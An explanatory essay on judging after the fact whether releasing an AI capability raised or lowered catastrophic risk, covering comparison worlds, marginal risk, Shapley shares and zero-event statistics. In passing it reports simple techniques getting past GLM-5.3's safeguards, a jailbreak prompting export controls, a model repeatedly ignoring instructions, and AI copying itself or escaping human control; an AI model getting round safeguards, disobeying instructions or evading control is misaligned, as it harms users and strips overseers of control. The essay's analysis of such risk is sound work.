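# Judging after the fact whether a deployed AI capability raised or lowered catastrophic risk

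## Why the absence of a catastrophe does not settle the question

Retrospective risk attribution means estimating, after a decision, how much that decision changed the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one happened. People have long faced this problem with dangerous technologies, especially nuclear weapons. It now arises for artificial intelligence because developers have released models that can, for example, break into computer systems with little human help, and no disaster on the scale of a million deaths has followed. This record does not show whether the releases made such a disaster more or less likely, because a disaster can become more likely and still not happen.

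### Risk and outcome

Philosophers usually introduce the difference between risk and outcome with a pair of drunk drivers. In the version that *The Folk Concept of Luck* (Attie-Picker, 2019) describes, both drivers behave the same way and take the same risk, but one gets home without harming anyone and the other hits a passerby.

According to NHTSA's *drunk driving*, a page from the US highway-safety agency, a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre is about four times as likely to crash as a sober driver, and a driver at 0.15 is at least twelve times as likely. Yet nearly all drunk-driving trips end without a death. The CDC, the US public-health agency, estimates that American adults drove after drinking too much about 125 million times in 2020, and it counts 13,524 deaths in 2022 in crashes that involved alcohol-impaired drivers. That is about one death for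 every 9,000 trips, though the ratio is rough because the years differ and the number of trips comes from drivers' own answers to a survey.

Someone who sees one drunk driver get home safely learns almost nothing about the danger of drunk driving, since a sober driver would almost certainly have got home too. We know drunk driving is dangerous because we can compare drunk and sober drivers over millions of trips. An AI release happens only once, so we have no repeated cases to count and cannot observe what would have happened without it.

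Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a scenario with figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a worked example, the group puts the probability of an irreversible loss of human control at 75 percent if AI development runs at full speed through a critical period of about a year and a half. That figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Even if it were exactly right, there would be a one in four chance of avoiding that outcome, and people looking back would then see a stretch of rapid progress in which nothing terrible happened.

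### The basic terms

*Catastrophic risk* is the probability, over a stated period, of an event above a stated level of harm, such as the probability that an AI-assisted pandemic kills at least a million people before 2036. Authors set different thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as examples. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, instead uses expected harm, which weights the severity of each possible outcome by its probability. The choice of measure can change the verdict. For example, a release might make moderate disasters more common and the largest ones rarer, which could raise expected harm while lowering the probability of a million deaths.

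A *deployed capability* is something an AI system can do that people outside its developer can use, whether openly or under restricted access. When the US developer Anthropic gave selected cyber defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, the model's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) became a deployed capability. Anyone judging its effect on risk has to consider the terms of access, because the same model could lower risk if only a few hundred defenders can use it and raise risk if anyone can download it for free. *CENTRY* says that risk can change with the conditions of deployment and is not a fixed property of a model in isolation.

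The *hazard rate* is the probability of a catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Gan works in months and offers a simple example: a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of a catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It comes out slightly below 12 because the later months only matter if the earlier ones passed safely. (Safety engineers also use "hazard" for any potential source of harm, and in that sense Chin classes a dangerous model capability as a hazard.)

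A *comparison world* is an alternative history used to judge the actual one, for example one in which Anthropic released Mythos Preview a year later. There are many candidates, and the verdict can depend on which one a judge picks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world in which attackers do not use language models at all, and defines marginal risk as the risk that the models add relative to that world.

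*Retrospective risk attribution* subtracts the probability of a catastrophe without the release from the probability with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard rate over the five years after a release was 0.012 a year, and that it would have been 0.010 without the release. The probability of a catastrophe in those five years was then 5.8 percent with the release and 4.9 percent without it, so the release added a little under one percentage point. The chance of five years without a catastrophe was 94 percent with the release and 95 percent without it. Someone who knows only that no catastrophe occurred therefore has almost no way to tell which hazard rate applied, even though the release raised the yearly hazard by a fifth.

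### How one capability can push risk both ways

The most familiar way a release raises risk is by helping attackers. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu launched in August 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, published that analysis, so a result from another source is useful. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an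 openly available model.

Accidents can happen without an attacker. In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Gan uses the term "state hazard" for the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Such a model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it stays in use. He uses "step hazard" for the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

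Step hazard matters because a release can also raise risk in a less visible way, through competition. A successful release shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry, and they may save time by cutting safety work. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the hazard of its later models. If pressure from a rival led the laboratory to skip six months of this research, those models would carry roughly four times the hazard they otherwise would have. This figure depends on the scenario's assumed productivity of safety research, so it does little more than illustrate the mechanism.

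Some dangers that people associate with powerful AI do not depend on a model being released. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He considers this danger the same whether or not those governments publish their models. Anyone judging a particular release should count such risks only to the extent that the release hastened them.

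Of the ways such a capability may lower risk, defence has the most evidence. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could work with it before attackers had anything similar, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relays Zhipu's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. But finding a flaw lowers risk only once somebody has repaired it and users have installed the repair, because until then the discovery is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

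Releases can also help safety research and serve as a warning. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Vanya Cohen, who had built a copy of the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop others from replicating it. If so, the caution reduced safety in at least one way. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, thought the staged release was a useful experiment because it made researchers debate how to publish risky work before the stakes were high. If he was right, anyone who looks only at what people did with the model would miss the part of the benefit that came from the caution itself.

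A verdict therefore depends on the capability's net effect on risk. In the invented example above, better-equipped attackers might have added 0.005 a year to the hazard while better-defended software removed 0.003, leaving the increase of 0.002. If the defensive effect had been 0.007, the release would have made a catastrophe less likely, even with attackers just as well equipped. The verdict also depends on the period it covers, because a head start for defenders lowers risk while it lasts, but the benefit that remains afterwards depends on how much they repaired.

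Nobody can yet calculate this with real figures. Three attack scenarios out of thirteen and 2,436 vulnerabilities are in different units, and neither converts directly into a probability of a million deaths. Most cyberattacks, even very damaging ones, come nowhere near that death toll, so evidence that a model helps hackers bears on catastrophic risk only together with an argument about how an attack could become that deadly.

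### Two opposite mistakes

"Nothing happened, so it was safe" is the more respectable of the two arguments because it is based on a record. The political scientist John Mueller makes a version of it in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He lists eminent people who wrongly predicted the end of civilisation, including Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. He presents the current fear of AI as the latest in this series.

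Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent the war, so the fact that it did not come is strong evidence against him. A decade without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within that decade, because anyone who believes the claim also expects a 90 percent chance that the decade will end safely. Mueller finds this slippery, and writes that in ten years the alarmists will be free to announce that they were 90 percent right. He has a point. If a decade without a catastrophe can hardly count against a warning, the people who issue the warning should offer some other kind of evidence. But such a decade can hardly count as evidence of safety either. Mueller also cites, with approval, the view that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to, and if restraint is the reason nothing happened, the danger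 was real.

Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, responds to a report by the news site Axios that AI companies are rehearsing for a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expect within six to twelve months. In Lawson's view, people in cyber policy have repeated this kind of warning for thirty years without the predicted disaster occurring. If the year passes without the attack, that will be much stronger evidence against a confident forecast of this kind than a decade without a catastrophe would be against a forecast that put the chance at 10 percent.

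Lawson's other complaint concerns the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a capability was dangerous because something alarming happened. He argues that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, and the worry of serious people as grounds for more worry. People can make the same mistake with real incidents. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that recent testing failures at leading AI laboratories happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted their keepers, and that cybersecurity standards already several years old would have prevented them. If so, the incidents are evidence about how laboratories run tests, but they don't show that the models are safe. A hole in a test environment leads to an incident only if a model goes through it, and a careful judge would want to know how often models do.

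Governments can act on a warning before anyone has worked out what it implies. Mike Masnick reported at Techdirt that in June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut down access to them. The administration acted because Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but how much it adds to catastrophic risk depends on what the model then does for an attacker and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The controls may have been the right response to an uncertain danger, but the jailbreak alone could not establish that the release had raised the risk.

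### Who needs a verdict

Developers need a judgment about past releases each time they decide how to release the next model. Anthropic has much more reason to repeat the restricted release of Mythos Preview if it gave defenders time that they used well than if similar models would have taken just as long to spread anyway and the flaws went unrepaired. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers test again, rather than reasoning from the last release, whenever there is a material change in training, in the model's ability to use tools or in the form of release. It also warns that comparing a model with existing tools on release day does not show how much harm may follow later, as users modify the model.

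*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The code of practice under the AI Act asks for "state of the art" methods, but there is no agreement on what those are. Proposals for numerical limits make the lack of agreed methods more obvious. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading company at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. By Gan's formula, a company exactly at that limit has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without catastrophe, and a company at twice the limit has a 79 percent chance, so a regulator could not tell from one year without catastrophe which of the two it was dealing with.

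Branches of law differ in how much weight they give to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that US tort law treats negligence that leads to harm differently from negligence that does not, and that US criminal law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. By contrast, the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime for at least some offences. Where liability depends on harm, a court will need to judge the risk of a release mainly after something has gone wrong, to decide whether the developer was careless. Where the law penalises the risk itself, a court can face the same question even if nobody was hurt.

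Funders perhaps have the least evidence to guide them. Someone choosing between grants for software repair and grants for safety research would like to know how much risk each removes per dollar, but Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

### The order of the steps

The work has a natural order, because each step limits what the next can establish.

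1. State what is under judgment: the capability, the date and terms of its release, the level of harm and the period.
2. Choose the comparison world, and do so before weighing the evidence, since a judge who chooses late can pick the world that gives the preferred answer.
3. Work out which hazard rates the uneventful record rules out. Usually these are only the very high ones.
4. Reconstruct the comparison world in detail: who else would have supplied the capability, how soon, and what defenders would have done in the meantime.
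5. Collect the near misses, including those in which the capability helped to stop the harm.
6. Compare groups or periods with and without the capability, wherever such groups exist.
7. Ask experts for the probabilities that are still missing, one route at a time, with precautions against the pull of knowing how things turned out.
8. Add the routes together and give the net change as a range. If the range includes zero, the evidence does not yet show whether the release raised or lowered the risk.

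## Choosing what to compare the release with

Two judges can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether it made a catastrophe more likely, because they compare it with different alternatives. Nuclear weapons look much worse compared with a world in which nobody built them than with one in which Nazi Germany built them first. Judges can also disagree because they consider different capabilities, periods or harms, or because they use different people's probabilities.

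### The choices that fix the question

A release usually makes several capabilities available together, and the verdict can differ for each. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay written shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, argues that publishing the weights of a model that can help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm. It also argues that publishing a model that can speed up AI research by half, or one that can copy itself and keep running without human help, would probably do more harm than good.

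With open weights, the judge also has to decide which version of the model to assess. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends assessing the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced user could draw out by training the model further, because even a little further training can remove the developer's safeguards. By that standard, a release can deploy a capability even if the safeguards block it at launch.

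The choice of comparison world usually matters most. A world where the technology was never built suits questions about the technology as a whole. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates the yearly damage from each, first with attackers making little or no use of AI and then with attackers using the best systems of the day. The estimated damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine. The paper advises against relying on the exact numbers. Its result concerns AI systems in general and cannot show what any single release added, because an attacker who lacks one model can often use another.

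A later release is closer to what a developer could have done. Waiting also keeps other options open, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward.

Releasing the capability to fewer people is also a realistic alternative. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded after six months of working groups, interviews and a survey that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens. That conclusion rests on expert judgment, and the study mapped risks without weighing them against what defenders gain from the same access. According to the open-weight framework, which GLM-5.3's developer helped to write, vetted security partners evaluated that model first, other users then got access through the company's servers, and the company published the weights last. A judge could therefore make a narrower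 comparison, between what happened and a world in which the company stopped before publishing the weights.

Developers in a race tend to favour comparing the release with a scenario in which a rival released the capability first. The verdict then depends on lead time, which is how long the capability was available before someone else would have supplied it anyway. For a model such as Mythos Preview, the obvious evidence is the dates on which rivals reached the same level.

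Changing which harm is counted, or over what period, can reverse a verdict even when the comparison world stays the same. The 2025 essay estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. It compares this with a world that has no such open models and has good safeguards on closed ones. The essay still favours the releases on balance, because outside researchers could use them to study how to control later, much stronger systems, and because the public would see what AI can do. Its writer puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in 80,000 would save as many lives in expectation as these models would take in a year.

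Nobody can measure a change that small, and one reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models then available. But the disagreement comes from which harms people count and over how long. Such a release will seem harmful to someone who counts pandemic deaths over five years, but it may not to someone who counts every kind of catastrophe over thirty.

An evaluator also has to choose which probability of catastrophe to use. One option is the objective chance, which depended on facts that nobody fully knew, such as how many groups wanted to make a weapon and how far they had got. Another is the probability that a well-informed person would have given on release day, and a third is the probability that such a person would give to the same period now, knowing what has come to light since. Suppose a developer's tests found no dangerous capability, and a year later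 researchers discovered a simple prompt that unlocked one. The release added almost no risk judged by the evidence available on release day, but a good deal more judged by the evidence available now.

Questions of blame are suited to the evidence available at the time of release. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that moral responsibility depends on knowledge and intention as well as on causation. A developer that wants to decide better next time can use the evidence available now, but that evidence includes the fact that no catastrophe happened. Taking that fact as given puts the probability of a past catastrophe at zero. The judge should instead use what later events revealed about attackers, defences and the model to estimate how likely a catastrophe was as things stood on release day.

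### The difference between two worlds

Once these choices are in place, the effect of the release is the risk in the actual world minus the risk in the comparison world. The earlier examples kept the hazard rate constant. If it changes over time, and h(t) is its value at time t, the risk over a period is

R = 1 − exp(−∫h(t)dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard from the start of the period to the end. When the hazards are small, R is almost equal to the integral, so one can add up the annual risks and skip the exponential.

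In an invented case, the hazard is 0.20 percent a year without the capability. With it, the hazard is 0.40 percent a year for two years, while attackers have the advantage, and then 0.15 percent a year, because defences have improved.

Against "never built", the release looks bad at first. Two years at 0.40 percent make 0.8 percent, compared with 0.4 percent without the capability, so the release adds 0.4 percentage points. Over ten years, the world with the release accumulates 0.8 percent and then eight years at 0.15, which comes to 2.0 percent, exactly what ten years at 0.20 would give. Over twenty years, the totals are 3.5 percent with the release and 4.0 percent without it, so the release lowers the risk by half a point. (The exact formula gives 0.48.)

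Now suppose a rival would have released the same thing six months later. The comparison world then has half a year at 0.20 percent a year, two years at 0.40 and the rest of the decade at 0.15. Its two-year risk is 0.7 percent, so the actual release adds only 0.1 percentage points. Its ten-year risk is 2.025 percent, so the release lowers the ten-year risk by 0.025 percentage points.

For a third comparison, suppose the developer could have given the capability only to defenders for the first two years. This would have kept the hazard at 0.25 percent, and it would then have fallen to 0.15 percent as before.

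| Comparison world | Effect over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | +0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A rival releases it six months later | +0.1 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Only defenders have it for two years | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

*Effect of the release on the probability of a catastrophe, in percentage points.*

A developer that defended this release by citing the half-point reduction over twenty years would have calculated correctly, but it would still have passed over a safer way to release the same capability.

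The second row also shows the effect of lead time. Both worlds go through the two dangerous years, so those years cancel out over a long period. The remaining difference is half a year at 0.15 percent instead of 0.20. In general, the long-run effect is the lead time times the difference between the eventual hazard and the original one. With a lead time of three years instead of six months, the ten-year reduction in this example would be 0.15 points.

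The cancellation depends on the rival's release carrying the same risk as the first developer's. If the rival would have published open weights where the first developer kept control of its model, the risk in the comparison world's two bad years might be much higher than 0.40 percent. If the first release made the rival hurry, the world would otherwise have waited longer than the rival's actual release date suggests.

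### Marginal risk

AI companies usually consider a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats heightened marginal risk as one characteristic of the dangers that company safety frameworks should cover. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

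Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave marginal risk its best-known form in AI. They noted that open models could describe pandemic pathogens accurately, but that people could already find the same information on the internet. So accuracy alone did not show that the models had added any danger. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
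2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found several incomplete. They still found clear evidence that open models had added to the harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because the models allowed people with no particular skill to make them. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in using an open model to automate the discovery of software flaws. That finding dates from early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for a model like GLM-5.3, which can do far more.

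The fourth and fifth steps matter most for judgments after the fact. In the fourth, Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo, such as the developer offering the same model only through its own servers. In the fifth, they ask the analyst to anticipate how defences will change. In the worked example, a study that measured only attackers' gains on launch day would find the rise to 0.40 percent but miss the later fall to 0.15 percent.

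### Baseline creep

Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the yearly hazard by 5 percent over its previous level. Each developer can call its own increase small, but after the tenth release the hazard is 63 percent higher than at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to a choice between two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Every model can look acceptable against a post-AI baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could therefore rise undetected.

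Competition makes this worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor offered a similar capability with weaker ones. Under such a rule, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer can satisfy any limit on marginal risk without slowing down, by making the same progress in smaller, more frequent steps.

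Marginal risk is more practical to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence is thin, which makes absolute risk very hard to estimate, but evaluators can often put two models through the same test. Risk also creeps up across releases partly because nobody keeps a running total. If each release is measured from the level the last one left, the increases add up to the total, and anyone who records them can see it. The open-weight framework therefore calls for developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release.

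Another response is to fix the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this in a footnote to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline cannot gradually shift, but each year it becomes less like any option a developer still has, and it gets harder to estimate what attackers and defenders would have been doing in that world.

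The same policy also requires the company to report absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the risk others already impose. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. OpenAI promises that if it lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor, it will say so publicly and keep them stronger than the competitor's.

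How far these promises can be trusted depends on who checks them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the new reports but point out that the company still mostly assesses itself. They also note that the escape clause in the earlier policy gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution was small even when it was not. A later judge would therefore do well to recompute a company's estimate of its marginal contribution against a fixed baseline before relying on it.

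### Several developers at once

A running total works when releases come one after another, but it fails when developers release similar models at about the same time and each compares the actual world with one that lacks only its own model.

Suppose two developers release equivalent models. Either model alone would add 0.4 points to the two-year risk, and both together also add 0.4, because an attacker needs only one. Removing just one model would leave the risk unchanged, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal effect of zero, even though the two releases together raised it. Meta's 2025 framework was vulnerable to this problem because it counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.

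A release has exactly zero marginal effect only under special conditions. Williams and colleagues list three for deliberate misuse: attackers know about the other model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using the two together. Accidents are different because the harm, from bad medical advice for example, grows with the number of users. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the second nearly doubles the risk.

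The overlap returns, however, when the individual dangers are very large. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined three developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligent system and a 10 percent chance of making it safe. The first system built determines the outcome for everyone. The probability of doom is 86.4 percent with two developers, and the third raises it by only 2.88 percentage points, to 89.28 percent.

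The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint effect of this kind. The calculation adds the developers one at a time, assigns each the resulting change in risk, and averages over all possible orders. In the case of the two equivalent models, whichever developer comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each has a share of 0.2. The three developers in the commenter's scenario each have a share of 29.76 points, about ten times the marginal figure.

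The calculation takes slightly more work when developers would add different amounts of risk. Suppose developer A publishes open weights and would add 0.4 points of risk alone, developer B keeps its model behind safeguards and would add 0.2 alone, and together they add 0.5.

| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, then A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

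The shares sum to the joint effect of 0.5. The ordinary marginal effects, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, sum to only 0.4, which leaves 0.1 points attributed to neither developer. When two models are dangerous only in combination, the marginal effects sum to more than the joint effect, because each developer appears responsible for all of it.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to the actions of interacting AI agents and explains its advantages. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and an action that never affects the risk gets zero. The method still requires a comparison world, because it starts from a baseline with none of the releases.

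The essay *Shapley values* (2019) argues that the method handles cases with several agents better than counterfactual comparison does. That is right for dividing responsibility but not for choosing what to do. In the example of the two equivalent models, B's share is 0.2 points, but B would have prevented nothing by staying out alone. If A and B had agreed to hold back, they would have prevented the full 0.4 points. A regulator who can bind both should therefore look at the joint effect, while a developer acting alone should look at the marginal effect of its own release.

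Courts faced this problem long before AI. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, so none is liable under the usual "but-for" test, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Some courts would nevertheless hold all five liable. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use the Shapley value to divide responsibility in such cases, and by symmetry each mine would have a fifth. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that the but-for test can give wrongdoers poor incentives, while dividing liability by Shapley value gives them the right ones if they act simultaneously.

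*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that dividing blame by Shapley value may give larger contributors more of it than people find intuitive. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez show that a weighted Shapley value matches the two steps that an influential restatement of American tort law recommends, apportioning first by causation and then by responsibility. Under this approach, two developers who added the same risk could bear different shares of the blame if only one had tested carefully.

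### Punitive damages for risk taken

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages against AI developers for taking uninsurable risks, meaning risks of harm too large for any company or insurer to cover. At one to ten million dollars a life, the range that the 2025 essay on open weights uses, a million deaths would cost one to ten trillion dollars. Ordinary liability does little to deter a developer from risking a harm that large, because the developer could never pay the damages. Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing a case about a smaller harm would use punitive damages to add the missing deterrent.

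Here is how a court might set the amount, using invented figures. Suppose a release carried a 0.1 percent chance of a ten-trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected loss of ten billion dollars. Suppose the same weakness also had a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that led to a lawsuit. To make the developer face the whole expected loss in advance, a court hearing the smaller case would have to award one hundred billion dollars on top of compensation.

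The court would therefore need to estimate how much risk the release had created, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the award. If the true chance of the catastrophe was 0.01 percent, the right award was ten billion dollars. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range. Defenders of the proposal can answer that ordinary damages already value uninsurable risk at zero, and that zero is also wrong whenever the risk is real.

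American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and it ruled in 2007 that juries may not use punitive awards to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If the smaller accident did a billion dollars of damage, the award above would be a hundred times the compensation, and it would be meant to charge the defendant for harm that other people could have suffered but didn't.

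The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, because a danger that gives no warning would never bring a developer to court in time. Developers' ability to pay may matter less than expected, at least for moderate awards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay damages in the traditional sense. That finding may not hold for awards in the hundreds of billions.

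A developer in court would also contest the comparison. It could argue that a rival was six months behind, which in the worked example cuts the added two-year risk from 0.4 points to 0.1. If the rival had released an equivalent model at the same time, the developer could argue that its own release added no risk. Shapley shares would counter the second argument but not the first, because a rival that never released anything can't be assigned a share. The developer might also show evidence that better defences had lowered the risk over twenty years, and the court would have to decide whether a long-run benefit to everyone excuses two years of higher risk.

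## What years without a catastrophe can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, and selected defenders have had Mythos Preview for less than a year. Both records contain zero catastrophes, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much we can infer from a count of zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent of one another. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. An upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

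(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 81 years this comes to 3.7 percent a year (3.6 without the approximation). If the annual probability had been any higher, the chance of 81 years without a catastrophe would have been less than 5 percent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients. The approximation is inaccurate for smaller numbers. For two years without a catastrophe, it gives an impossible upper limit of 150 percent on the yearly risk, while the exact formula gives 78 percent.

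The result is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using such bounds to compare risks. Judged by these bounds, a two-year-old AI capability would look about twenty times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, only because it is newer.

### Weighing two hazard rates against each other

A Bayesian calculation avoids this trap by asking how much better one hazard rate predicts the record than another does.

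| Annual probability of catastrophe | Chance of 2 quiet years | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 44% |
| 3.7% | 92.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 0.02% |

The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe is 92 percent if the annual hazard is 0.1 percent and 44 percent if it is 1 percent, so 81 quiet years favour the lower hazard by a factor of about 2.1. Someone who initially thought the two hazards equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 68 percent. Two quiet years favour it by a factor of only 1.02, which would raise that person's probability from 50 percent to 50.5 percent. It would take about 330 quiet years to favour the lower hazard by twenty to one.

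A year or two without a disaster after a model's release is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence to its developer that the model is safe. The effect of the release on the risk is even harder to detect. In the earlier invented example, it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to favor a hazard of 0.010 a year over one of 0.012 at odds of twenty to one.

Short records can test only forecasts of very high risk, such as the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent over a year and a half. Getting through such a period without a catastrophe would be four times as likely if the risk were negligible as if it were 75 percent.

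A long record without a catastrophe can be strong evidence against a high estimate of annual risk. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) says that eighty years without nuclear use would have astonished the experts of the late 1940s, who doubted that civilisation would survive much longer. If their fear amounted to a risk of 10 percent a year, the eighty-year record is more than 2,000 times as likely under a risk of 1 percent as under theirs. But Katzenstein also cites the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of 0.35 percent a year for a large-scale nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of getting through 81 years without one was 75 percent, and the chance of at least one in the next 200 years is about even.

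### Has great war become rarer since 1945?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after the Second World War the "long peace", because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly despite many provocations. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this peace was part of a wider decline in violence. Statisticians disagree about whether the long peace can be distinguished from luck. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes a nineteenth-century writer who took an earlier peace of nearly forty years, which had recently ended, as a sign that wars were becoming less frequent, but the two world wars followed.

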